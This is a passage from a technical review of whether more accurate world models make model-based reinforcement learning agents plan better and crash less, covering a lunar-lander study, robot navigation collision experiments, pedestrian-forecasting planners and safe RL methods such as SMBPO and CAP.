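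The world model is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. Its state has 256 numbers of memory and 16 numbers that it samples at random. At each training step the model predicts those 16 numbers, then corrects them using the new observation. The loss penalizes the size of the correction and errors in predicting the observation, the reward and the end of the episode. The study tests whether an agent gets better as its model's long forecasts become more accurate. It does not compare training horizons, because the model's training is close to one-step.

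Two people flew the 872 training episodes, which deliberately include clean landings, near misses and crashes. The MPC planner searches 25 steps ahead. It samples 384 action sequences, keeps the 48 with the highest predicted reward, and samples new ones around those, for four rounds in all. Its landings take about 380 steps, so each plan covers only a small part of the flight.

Each run lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint every five. The planner then flew 20 episodes with each of the 100 checkpoints. Returns varied so much between episodes that the average of 20 had a standard error of about 22 points. Even if all 100 checkpoints were equally good, the highest score would be about 55 points above the average by chance. Smolyanskiy and Shock therefore smoothed the scores over seven neighboring checkpoints, or 140 episodes.

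### Return collapsed while the loss kept falling

In the original run, the smoothed return peaked at 153 near epoch 310, dropped sharply after epoch 380 and was −55 at epoch 405. The validation loss on held-out data kept improving throughout, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected one from after the collapse.

This run was interrupted at epoch 300, close to its peak, and resumed with part of the optimizer's state reset, which may have contributed to the collapse. However, an uninterrupted run with the same seed on the same type of graphics processor (GPU) also collapsed, from 99 to an average of −32 over its last ten checkpoints. Deliberately resetting the optimizer state hurt one healthy run moderately and left another unharmed.

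Control collapsed in five of eight runs that differed only in their random seed. In a later set of 12 runs, the error in predicted cumulative reward over 25 steps kept falling in 10. The other two had learned from scripted flights and never controlled the lander well. This is strong evidence against using long-horizon error to choose a checkpoint, because cumulative reward over 25 steps is almost exactly what the planner maximizes. However, the error was measured on recorded actions, and the planner chooses its own.

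### Errors that all plans share

A planner chooses by comparing plans, so if a model scores every plan 10 points too high, the planner's choice stays the same and removing the error would not improve it. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* They fixed a list of 128 of the planner's final candidates for each starting state and ran all of them in the simulator. Every checkpoint then chose from the same list, so differences in the search could not affect the result.

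Further training lowered prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. In one case, where a robot had to move a cube, the error fell by 23% and the choice changed in 80% of states. Only 13% of choices improved, while 16% got worse.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured the shared error directly. It made up most of the squared error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the errors that differed between plans led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Shared error isn't always harmless, however, because correcting it worked better on two tasks in a separate experiment with another model.

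The planner must have started choosing worse plans, because shared error can explain why better forecasts fail to help but not why the lander's return fell.

### Runs that should have been the same

The run that collapsed from 99 to −32 was repeated with the same seed, data and settings on a newer GPU. This time the return peaked at 168 and still averaged 158 at the end. Different processors can round and add numbers slightly differently, and training can amplify the differences. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same effect in agents with identical starting networks and exploration seeds, in an environment without randomness. Their results diverged as training went on because of the GPU alone. Five runs with every source of randomness removed matched exactly.

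If five in eight runs collapse by chance, two runs trained with the same loss will have different outcomes 47% of the time. If an experiment compares only a single one-step model with a single multi-step model, any difference between them could easily be due to chance rather than the training loss.

The first version of the lander study also relied on a single run. Smolyanskiy computed 40 measures for each of the run's 100 checkpoints and compared them with return. The measure most strongly correlated with return was the share of the reward prediction's sensitivity that lies in directions of the internal state that also affect predicted observations, with a rank correlation of −0.71. But neighboring checkpoints are very similar, and the run included only one collapse. Across this run and the later ones, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and both healthy and collapsing runs included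 positive and negative values. An alarm based on the measure, with its threshold fixed in advance, detected two collapses in the later set of 12 runs, missed six and raised one false alarm.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the reproduction of a world model on the two-room task, includes a similar retraction. It reports a planning advantage of 39 percentage points in a test planned in advance, with a p-value below one in ten million. On a different checkpoint, the advantage became a deficit of 6 points. The p-value accounted for variation between episodes but not between trained models.

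Smolyanskiy and Shock then widened the search to 27 offline measures, including validation loss and several multi-step errors. They summarized each measure over a run in four ways, such as its final value or its trend, and tested whether any of the resulting 108 candidates predicted how far return would fall or where it would end up across 17 runs. With so many candidates and so few runs, some will correlate strongly by chance. To account for this, they used a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs many times and records the best correlation each time. None of the 108 candidates correlated strongly enough to pass this test.

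The best candidate was the trend in cumulative-reward error, with a rank correlation of 0.82. On the 12 new runs, its correlations with the two outcomes were −0.17 and −0.09. A moderate relationship could easily go undetected in 12 runs, but a strong one should have been detectable.

### A crash predicted at a tenth of its cost

The result most relevant to safety is about the crash penalty. Smolyanskiy and Shock replayed recorded crashes through the models from eight runs. When given the observation of the crash itself, the models predicted a reward of about −80, fairly close to the true −100. When predicting the crash reward 25 steps ahead, they predicted only −7 to −10.

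Other rewards can easily outweigh such a small penalty. A plan gains 10 points, equal to the predicted crash penalty, by bringing the lander a tenth of a unit closer to the pad, where one unit is the distance from the center of the screen to its edge. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the planner follows the shaping reward, which favors the slow, straight descents they observed. These descents also happen to be fairly safe, but the same underestimate would be much more dangerous if the task rewarded speed.

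Squared error is probably part of the reason the model leaves out the crash, the most important event in the episode. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) makes this argument for rare rewards in general. Predicting the −100 crash penalty one step too early produces two errors of 100, for a total squared error of 20,000, while predicting no penalty at all produces only 10,000. If the crash is equally likely at any of ten steps, the best prediction is −10 at each, for a total of 9,000. A model trained on squared error may therefore predict a small penalty even when the lander is certain to crash.

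In that last case the ten predictions still add up to −100, so a planner that sums them could avoid the crash. Smolyanskiy and Shock's explanation holds only if the rest of the penalty is missing, rather than spread over neighboring steps. They do think imagined rollouts barely reproduce the end of an episode.

The rarity of crashes also contributes, since an episode in the lander data lasts 207 steps on average and has at most one crash. Lee and colleagues trained the model on more sequences that contained rare rewards. This helped, but agents learned faster when the researchers spread each reward over neighboring steps before training. Their rare rewards were for completing tasks, but the same reasoning applies to rare penalties.

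The extreme case is a model trained without any examples of the dangerous event. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a safe action that earns nothing and an unsafe one that has a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1. If the model predicts a cost of 0 for both, the agent prefers the unsafe action however heavily it weights the cost. The lander's models do predict a penalty, but only about a tenth of its real size. If the penalty were a separate safety cost, multiplying the predicted value by ten would roughly correct it, but would also magnify every false alarm.

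However, the underestimate does not explain the collapse. It was about the same in all eight runs, including the healthy ones, and changes in it did not track the fall in return.

Little evidence supports model exploitation, the most obvious explanation for the collapses. In nine runs, the states predicted during planning did not move further from the training data as training went on, but this test stopped before the legs touched the ground, so it did not cover the landing. Only the most severe collapse showed a clear sign of exploitation. Near the ground, the planner's predicted return doubled while the real return fell to −17. Inaccurate dynamics may not be the cause at all, since agents that learn from fixed data can collapse even when their dynamics are exact.

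### Catastrophic landings beside mean return

Smolyanskiy and Shock also count episodes with a return below −100, which they call catastrophic. With the checkpoints from epochs 280 and 310 of the original run, the planner averaged returns of 163 and 156 over 20 episodes and had no catastrophic episodes. A policy that imitated successful human landings averaged 186 but had one. As with the nine racing laps, 20 episodes are too few to conclude much about rare failures.

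A larger test used policies trained entirely inside the world model, in 15-step rollouts. Smolyanskiy and Shock saved 20 versions of the policy for each world model and flew each version for 100 episodes. These are the results for the version with the best mean return and the version with the best worst-case return:

| Epoch of the world model | Best mean: return | Best mean: catastrophes | Best worst case: return | Best worst case: catastrophes |
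|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 178 | 5 | 141 | 0 |
| 60 | 206 | 5 | 182 | 8 |
| 100 | 223 | 1 | 65 | 0 |
| 280 | 218 | 2 | 191 | 0 |
| 300 | 206 | 0 | 138 | 0 |
| 310 | 210 | 2 | 196 | 0 |

The best-mean policies from epochs 60 and 300 had the same return, but one had five catastrophes and the other none. All of these figures make the policies look somewhat better than they are, because the same 100 episodes were used to choose and score them. On 100 new episodes, the mean return of the best-mean policy from epoch 280 fell from 218 to 190, and its catastrophes rose from two to five. A policy trained without a world model averaged 184 and had one catastrophe. The difference in catastrophes could be chance, but the policy with the higher mean return had more of them.

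Even these counts miss some crashes. A lander that gains 140 points by approaching the pad and then crashes finishes at about +40, which is not catastrophic by this definition. A low return doesn't always mean a crash either, since firing the main engine for all 600 steps of a test episode subtracts 180 points for fuel. The drop in mean return from 153 to −55 probably involved many more crashes, but we can't tell how many from mean return alone.

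### Choosing a checkpoint by flying it

Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small amount of closed-loop testing instead of an offline score. They cite *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much return can be lost by selecting a model on validation loss. On a simulated walking task, the model chosen that way gave a return of 39, while the best of 150 candidates gave 4,002. The figures were 821 and 2,073 on a hopping task, and 5,978 and 6,607 on a running task. Earlier work had found that a model's likelihood on recorded data and the agent's return can diverge, but these gaps are unusually large.

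Their alternative is to try one model's policy for a few episodes, use the result to estimate how similar models would do, and use those estimates to pick the next model to try. This took about 20 to 50 episodes, or 1% to 2.5% as much data as the models had trained on. Testing every checkpoint of one lander run took 2,000 episodes, more than twice the number in the training data. Real test flights can crash, and Yang, Hung and colleagues note that their method doesn't make them safe. They suggest adding a safety filter or a cautious backup policy.

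The lander results may not extend to other tasks. Smolyanskiy and Shock repeated the eight-seed experiment on Reacher, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, and no run collapsed. If both tasks had the same collapse rate, all five collapses would occur on the lander only about 1% of the time, so the rates probably differ. The current observation and action almost completely determine the reward in Reacher, but explain only 29% of its variance in the lander task. Two tasks are too few to show whether this explains the difference in collapse rates.

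## Robot navigation: collisions under four world models

The lander studies mostly had to infer crashes from the return. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) counted a robot's collisions directly during navigation and measured ten-step prediction error for the same models. The most accurate model had half the error of the least accurate one, but the robot collided almost equally often under both. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because the planner's objective included no penalty for hitting an obstacle.

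### The robot, the models and the planner

A simulated robot has to reach a goal at least 4 metres away in a 10 m by 10 m arena. Eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones start in random positions, and the moving ones travel at up to 0.6 m/s. The robot senses obstacles with lidar, which measures distances of up to 5 metres along 32 laser beams. It also observes its own velocity and the goal's position. It can't observe the obstacles' velocities or anything behind them, so the environment is partially observable. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −5, and reaching the goal ends it with +5.

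Wang trained four models on the same 200 recorded episodes:

- The recurrent model is of the same general type as the lander's.
- The physics-plus-residual model adds a learned correction to equations of motion.
- The purely learned model replaces those equations with a neural network.
- The ensemble averages the predictions of three physics-plus-residual models.

All four world models were trained over ten predicted steps, with the gradient cut between steps. The study therefore varies the architecture and, in a separate test, the amount of data, but does not compare one-step with multi-step training.

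The MPC planner was the same for every model. At each step it sampled 50 action sequences and rolled each one out for ten steps. Wang trained each model four times and ran 50 episodes with each copy, which gives these averages:

| Model | Ten-step squared error | Collisions | Reached the goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.720 | 12% | 78% | −1.97 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | 38% | 52% | −4.49 |
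| Physics plus residual | 1.176 | 18% | 72% | −2.54 |
| Purely learned | 1.470 | 14% | 76% | −2.15 |

### Half the error, nearly as many collisions

The recurrent and purely learned models differ by only four collisions in 200 episodes. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in favour of the purely learned model to 9 in favour of the recurrent one, so there could be a real reduction of several points that these samples are too small to detect.

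The four copies of each model also have suspiciously similar collision rates. The rates differ by at most 4 percentage points, but with 50 episodes per copy, chance alone should spread them over about 10 points or more. The copies may have been tested on some of the same episodes, in which case the 200 episodes provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

In the most striking case, the ensemble's prediction error was 24% lower than that of a single physics-plus-residual model, but its collision rate was 38%, compared with 18% for the single model. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. It may result from how the ensemble combines its members' predictions. Wang's ensemble averages the states predicted by its three members, which can produce a state that none of them predicts. The ensembles of Lutter and colleagues instead kept each member's rollout separate and averaged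 the predicted rewards. Wang's result is therefore only weak evidence about ensembles in general.

Comparing architectures changes many things at once. Wang's data sweep is cleaner, because it varies only the number of training episodes for the purely learned model:

| Training episodes | Ten-step squared error | Collisions | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.42 | 16% | −2.27 |
| 50 | 2.30 | 14% | −2.20 |
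| 100 | 1.74 | 14% | −2.18 |
| 200 | 1.47 | 14% | −2.15 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 14% | −2.13 |

Prediction error fell by 70%, but collisions fell by only 2 points. The entire drop in collisions came with the first doubling of the data, and the next three doublings did not reduce them further.

### An objective without obstacles

The planner chose the action sequence with the lowest value of

$$C=d_{\text{goal}}(\hat s_{t+10})+0.01\sum_k\lVert a_k\rVert^2+\lambda R .$$

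The first term is the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan, and the second is a small penalty on effort. $R$ is a risk term with weight $\lambda$. In the four-model comparison, $\lambda$ was zero, so plans were ranked only by where they ended and how much effort they took. A plan that drives through an obstacle and ends 1 metre from the goal therefore ranks above a detour that ends 2 metres away, even if the model predicts every lidar reading perfectly.

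This is the same problem as with the car that is rewarded for speed but not penalized for hitting the wall. Wang, Fan and Huang prove more generally that if two models agree on every variable the planner uses, the agent behaves identically with both, however much they differ elsewhere. Wang's planner uses only the robot's predicted final position, so better forecasts of the obstacles could not directly improve its choices.

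They could still help indirectly if the model predicted that an obstacle stops the robot, because a blocked plan would then end further from the goal. But a collision ends the episode, so the recordings contain no examples of what happens afterwards. According to Wang, three of the four models also use an internal state that holds only the robot's position, heading and velocities. These models cannot store the positions of obstacles, which change with every episode.

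If anything, the robot collided less often than this account implies. Suppose it drives straight to a goal 6 metres away. About 4 metres of the path are exposed, excluding the goal itself and the area around the start, which Wang keeps clear. An obstacle of average size blocks a strip 1.2 metres wide, and there are 0.12 obstacles per square metre, so the robot would meet $4\times1.2\times0.12\approx0.58$ obstacles on average and hit at least one in about 44% of episodes. The ensemble's collision rate was close to that, at 38%, but the rate with the other models was 12% to 18%. Something else must have kept the robot away from many obstacles in those cases, perhaps a detail of the planner or simulator that the cost formula leaves out.

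### Equivalent in reward

Wang bases the claim that the models plan equally well on equivalence tests of mean reward. These tests check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin in either direction, and the margin here is 1 point. An episode that ends in a collision instead of at the goal loses 10 points, so ten extra collisions in 100 episodes would lower the mean by about 1 point. One model could therefore have a collision rate several percentage points higher than another's and still count as equivalent.

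The abstract describes all four models as equivalent, but the three pairwise tests cover only the single models, and the ensemble earned about 2 points less than they did. The tests' p-values are 0.003, 0.018 and 0.042. Wang says that all three are below 0.017, the threshold after correcting for three tests, and then that only 0.042 would fail, but 0.018 fails too. The mistake matters little, because a claim that all three pairs are equivalent requires every test to succeed and so needs no correction.

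The result also held for other planners. The recurrent and purely learned models earned equivalent reward with all five that Wang tried, including one that repeatedly refined its best candidates and one that used a learned value function. Wang also tested 12 combinations of planner horizon (5, 10 or 20 steps) and number of candidates (20 to 200), and the two models earned equivalent reward in 11 of them. The exception was the 20-step horizon with 20 candidates, where every model did badly. None of these tests added a penalty for hitting obstacles.

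Policies trained inside the models may be a better test, because such policies normally learn from predicted reward, which here includes the collision penalty. Across the four models, the policies' rewards differed by less than 0.4 points, the equivalent of four collisions in 100 episodes if all else is equal.

Wang limits the claim to partially observable environments with abrupt costs. Wang expects lower error to go with better planning when the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth. One of Wang's tests suggests that the claim may also hold without abrupt costs. On a pendulum with hidden damping and no collisions, the recurrent model's error was one eighth of the purely learned model's, but the rewards were −187 and −190. The difference in reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), which is weaker evidence than showing that the rewards were equivalent.

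### Errors that cancel between plans but not at a limit

Wang's explanation for the similar rewards is that hidden variables, such as the pendulum's damping, shift the predictions for every plan alike. Suppose the predicted cost of plan $i$ is wrong by $\mu+e_i$, where $\mu$ is the same for all plans and each $e_i$ is independent with mean zero and variance $v$. The planner puts two plans in the wrong order only if the difference between their own errors is larger than the gap $\Delta$ between their true costs. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

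$$P(\text{wrong order})\;\le\;\frac{2v}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2M}{(1+r)\,\Delta^2},\qquad M=\mu^2+v,\quad r=\frac{\mu^2}{v}.$$

Two models with different total error $M$ can therefore rank plans equally well if the less accurate one has a larger share of common error. (Wang's informal version has $r^2$ in place of $r$, which does not follow from this definition.) The guarantee is weak in practice because a planner with 50 candidates must rank 1,225 pairs correctly, and the combined bound exceeds 1 unless the standard deviation of the separate errors is less than about 2% of the smallest gap.

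Wang measured $r$ on the pendulum and found 3.1 for the recurrent model and 6.6 for the purely learned one. If those ratios apply to the reported errors of 0.184 and 1.501, the part of the error that differs between plans is about 0.045 for the recurrent model and 0.197 for the learned one. The recurrent model would still be more than four times as accurate, so common error would explain only part of the similarity in reward.

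The models may have earned similar rewards partly because they all ranked plans badly. Wang tried two ways of training a model to rank plans. In the first version, the model learned to predict the same outcome for every action. In the second, which used the true cost of each plan, prediction error rose more than eightfold and the model's top-ranked action still differed from the best one 94% of the time, as it had before. Picking at random would miss the best one 98% of the time if the planner had its usual 50 candidates.

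Common error matters more when a plan has to respect a fixed limit. Suppose a model places every plan half a metre too far from an obstacle. The plans stay in the same order of clearance, but one that would cut 0.2 metres into the obstacle now appears to clear it by 0.3 metres and passes the check. Even a ranking can suffer. Min and colleagues show that when a planner scores plans by squared distance from the goal, an error of $b$ in every predicted outcome changes the cost gap between plans $i$ and $j$ by

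$$2\,b^\top(\hat s_i-\hat s_j).$$

The gap is unaffected only if the error is at right angles to the difference between the two predictions. Wang's argument is therefore better for explaining similar rewards than for predicting similar collision rates when the planner has a real constraint.

### What happened when the planner counted obstacles

Wang then added four risk terms to the objective, one at a time, without retraining the models. These are the collision rates at the highest weight, $\lambda=5$:

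| Risk term | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Uncertainty of the dynamics model | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 14% |
| Time to collision | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% |

The 26% baseline matches neither the rate of any model in the earlier comparison (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%) nor their average of 20.5%, so results from the two tables are not comparable. For example, the learned predictor's 14% is a large improvement on 26%, but the purely learned model reached the same rate in the earlier comparison without a risk term.

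The distance term penalizes a plan according to how close the robot comes to an obstacle at its nearest point. The planner takes the robot's future positions from the world model but keeps the obstacles at their currently observed positions for all ten steps. The safest planner in the study therefore did not use predicted obstacle motion. Four of the obstacles move, so their observed positions soon go out of date, but replanning at every step probably made up for that.

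Prediction error could still cause collisions here, because a model that gets the robot's position wrong also gets its distance from every obstacle wrong. Measuring how often this happens would require running all four models with the same distance term and counting collisions again. Wang ran 200 episodes for each combination of risk term and weight, too few to compare the models within each combination. With the distance term, the collision rate is only 1%, so a better model could prevent few collisions. The rate is 11% with the time-to-collision term, so a better model could make a larger difference there.

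A robot that hardly moves can also have a low collision rate. Wang warns that too large a weight keeps the robot from reaching its goal and makes it no safer, and recommends the smallest weight that meets the safety target.

The time-to-collision term charges more for plans that come within 0.4 metres of an obstacle sooner. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, tested a related idea on a real robot that met ten volunteers one at a time in a corridor. Their robot steers away from a person as though pushed by a force. In one version the force depends on distance, and in another on

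$$t_c=\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{d\cdot v},$$

where $d$ is the vector between the robot and the person and $v$ the velocity at which they approach each other. Using $t_c$ improved the measures of safety. Averaging the force over the next two seconds of predicted motion added little to either version. For the $t_c$ version this is unsurprising, because the prediction assumed constant velocity and $t_c$ already makes the same assumption.

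The learned predictor is a small network that Wang trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. Given one step that led to a collision and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 97% of the time. This is hard to explain because, by Wang's description, the network receives only the robot's own state and action, and neither shows where the obstacles are. It may have had other inputs, or steps from the same episode may have appeared in both the training and test data.

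### Why the model was confident near obstacles

Many safe learning methods penalize uncertain plans, and some have reduced violations by doing so. Wang measured uncertainty by how much predictions of the next state differed, either across the models in an ensemble or across repeated runs of a single network with some connections switched off at random. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between this uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

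Wang's explanation is that an obstacle already in view is predictable. The models' predictions differed most in open areas where there was little data and nothing to hit. Suppose a route through unfamiliar open space has an uncertainty of 0.3, and a route through a familiar gap between two obstacles has 0.1. With an uncertainty weight of 5, the planner takes the gap even if it ends almost a metre further from the goal.

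This explains why the uncertainty penalty might fail to help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. A rise from 26% to 34% is 16 more collisions in 200 episodes. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the 95% interval would run from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 17. Wang used the same layouts for every risk term, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but the very small p-value Wang reports is for the comparison between the uncertainty penalty and the learned predictor, not the baseline. Wang also describes uncertainty as anti-correlated with safety, but a correlation of 0.11 with closeness to obstacles is better described as almost no relationship.

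Uncertainty is more useful when it concerns the hazard itself. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), the robot slows down when it is unsure whether it will collide, and not merely when it is unsure what it will observe next. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, put uncertainty about pedestrians' positions directly into the collision constraint. If the predicted position of a pedestrian has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, the robot must keep a distance $D$ from it such that

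$$\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\ge-2\ln\!\left(\frac{2\pi\sigma^2\,p}{A}\right),$$

where $p$ is the permitted collision probability and $A$ the area around the robot that the pedestrian must not enter. With $p=0.05$ and a combined radius of 0.6 metres, the robot keeps 0.81 metres away when $\sigma$ is 0.3 metres and 1.29 metres away when it is 0.6. The uncertainty widens the margin around a person and has no effect in empty space.

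A margin of this kind depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Cheraghi Pouria and her coauthors argue that the usual training loss can produce regions that are too small or too large, so they train the predictor so its stated confidence matches how often people end up inside each region. They report that this improves planning. As with the chance constraints of linear control, a predictor with a lower average error could still be more dangerous if it were overconfident.

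### Pedestrian forecasts in planners that avoid people

Studies of robots moving among pedestrians fill part of the gap in Wang's comparison. They vary the forecast of where people will walk while keeping the model of the robot fixed, and they use a planner explicitly designed to keep the robot away from people.

*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested two prediction models on a balancing robot that shared a small room with volunteers. One was a neural network, and the other assumed that people keep walking at the same velocity. The robot's planner penalized entering personal space. When three people moved around the robot cooperatively, the network's average prediction error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for constant velocity, but the closest distance between the robot and people did not differ significantly.

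The planner may have been too coarse to benefit from more accurate forecasts. It compared only ten straight paths, 36 degrees apart and each one second long. At the robot's preferred speed of 0.8 m/s, neighbouring paths end about half a metre apart, so a forecast that is 0.13 metres more accurate would seldom change which path looks best. The accuracy gain also depended on drawing 20 predictions from the network. With a single prediction, the network was less accurate than the constant-velocity model when the volunteer walked straight at the robot or suddenly turned back.

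Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, found a result that favours the hypothesis. Their planner treats the forecast as a hard constraint, so every plan must keep the robot and the predicted pedestrians from overlapping. They compared a neural network with constant velocity on a delivery robot:

| Pedestrians | Final forecast error: constant velocity | Final forecast error: network | Closest distance: constant velocity | Closest distance: network |
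|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 m | 0.69 m | 0.31 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 1.34 m | 0.86 m | 0.22 m | 0.30 m |
| 3 | 1.65 m | 0.87 m | 0.19 m | 0.26 m |

The hard constraint is a more likely reason than the size of the accuracy gain for why this robot benefited and the balancing robot did not. It rules out any plan forecast to be unsafe, whereas a personal-space cost can be outweighed by progress towards the goal. The accuracy gains were similar, with final error falling by 36% with two pedestrians and 47% with three, compared with 40% in the cooperative trials of Poddar and colleagues.

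With ten runs per predictor, three or four for each number of pedestrians, chance could also account for much of the difference. With the network, the robot took 26% longer to reach its goal when there were two pedestrians and 14% longer when there were three, so some of the extra distance from pedestrians may come from slower or more roundabout driving. Aslam and colleagues measured the closest distance, not the number of collisions. Passing at 0.30 metres instead of 0.22 leaves a larger margin, but the number of violations is the same if neither run ends in contact.

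## Safe learning algorithms that cut violations with one-step models

In Wang's navigation task, the robot collided far less often once the planner took obstacles into account, even though the model had not been retrained. Several safe reinforcement learning algorithms similarly reduce violations by making the agent more cautious, while fitting their dynamics models with ordinary one-step losses. They therefore show how much safety an agent can gain without better long-horizon predictions. The earliest ones here, from 2021 and 2022, are now outdated, but their ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time, are still informative.

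### How large a penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts from irrecoverable states, such as that of the car that can no longer stop before the wall. It assumes that there is some number $H^*$ such that any sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps. The car needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, so its $H^*$ is at most 20.

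The agent avoids violations because they are expensive. In its calculations, a forbidden state lasts forever and gives a reward of $-C$ at every step. To find out how large $C$ must be, suppose that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalty begins. Discounting gives all future steps a total weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first $H^*$ steps carry a share $1-\gamma^{H^*}$ of that weight and the penalty carries the rest, so the value $V_{\text{unsafe}}$ of such an action satisfies

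$$(1-\gamma)\,V_{\text{unsafe}}\;\le\;(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}\,C .$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action always has the higher value if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 when $H^*=10$ and about 1.73 when $H^*=100$. This minimum grows with $H^*$ because the agent collects more reward before the violation and because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. $C$ applies at every step, so the total discounted penalty, measured from the moment of the violation, is about 11 in the first case and 173 in the second, compared with a maximum possible return of 100.

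With no penalty and $H^*=10$, ten good steps followed by a fall could be worth 9.6 points, while a safe action might be worth 0, so the agent would do better to fall. With a penalty of $C=0.11$, the fall is worth at most −0.4, so the safe action is better.

This argument assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If any action has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest value is safe.

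The theorem requires only one-step predictions, but as with the proven error bounds of linear control, the predicted sets must contain the true next state for every state and action. Accuracy matters because it keeps these sets small, and if they are too large, no action looks good enough.

### The same algorithm with and without the penalty

The practical version, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains an ensemble of models to predict one step ahead. It rolls out the current policy for ten steps from recorded states, using a random member of the ensemble to predict each step, and trains the policy mostly on the resulting simulated data. An engineer supplies the rule for identifying violations, so the model has to predict only the state.

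The theorem for SMBPO assumes the worst prediction in the ensemble, but the experiments use the average because the worst case made the agent explore too little. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the experiments.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cheetah violates its constraint when its head touches the ground, and the others do when they fall over. The robots earn reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. Three of the tasks normally include a bonus for staying upright, which the researchers removed so that the reward would not already encode safety.

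With $C=0$, SMBPO becomes model-based policy optimization, the algorithm that Benechehab and colleagues followed on cart-pole. Both versions learn their models in the same way. The version without the penalty learned about as efficiently but caused more violations during training. SMBPO also matched or beat the returns of several model-free safe algorithms with a fraction of their violations. Thomas and colleagues plot return against cumulative violations, averaged over five runs, and give no totals. When they fixed $C$ at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

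This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce violations without any change to the training loss. But the models also differ between agents, because each agent collects its own data, and a robot that falls less often gives its model fewer examples of falling. The agent with $C=0$ also still has an incentive to avoid falling, since a fall ends the episode and forfeits all future reward.

The researchers also tried rollouts of 5 and 10 steps and found that 10 worked slightly better. The theory predicts this if some violations take more than five steps to develop, but the researchers don't say whether the gain was in safety or in return.

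A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), reran SMBPO on the same four robots. SMBPO again combined large returns with few violations and did much better than two model-free algorithms. The paper's own method, which learns to predict risk directly without a dynamics model, did slightly worse than SMBPO on ant and cheetah and better on hopper and humanoid. On these tasks, an agent can therefore avoid falls about as well without model rollouts.

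### A cost that rises with uncertainty

SMBPO makes violations expensive, but that doesn't help much if the model underestimates how often they happen. Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), the method of Ma and colleagues, raises the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain. Its planner has to satisfy

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le C,$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty, $\kappa$ its weight, and $C$ once more the permitted cost. By the bound that Ma and colleagues prove, the real cost also stays within the limit if the added term is at least as large as the effect of the model's error. They can compute such a term for a small grid world, but it is so conservative that sometimes no policy satisfies the constraint.

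In practice they therefore use a rougher measure. For ordinary state observations, $u$ is the largest spread that any member of the ensemble predicts for the next state. For camera images, it is the disagreement between members. The weight then adapts to the real cost $J_c$ of each episode:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c-C)\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, an episode that exceeds the limit by 10 raises $\kappa$ by 0.1, and an episode that stays 10 below lowers it by the same amount, so the agent can make up for a poor model without improving it.

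Ma and colleagues first compared different penalty weights in 100 random grid worlds, where the agent computed 30 successive policies as it gathered data. With no penalty ($\kappa=0$), an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the cost limit. With a fixed weight of 0.1 the average was 0.7, and with the adaptive weight it was zero. The zero is slightly puzzling, because they explain the high return of CAP's first policy by suggesting that it may violate the constraint. By the end of training, the agent with no penalty had an average cost below the limit and the highest return, so the penalty was useful mainly while the model was still poor.

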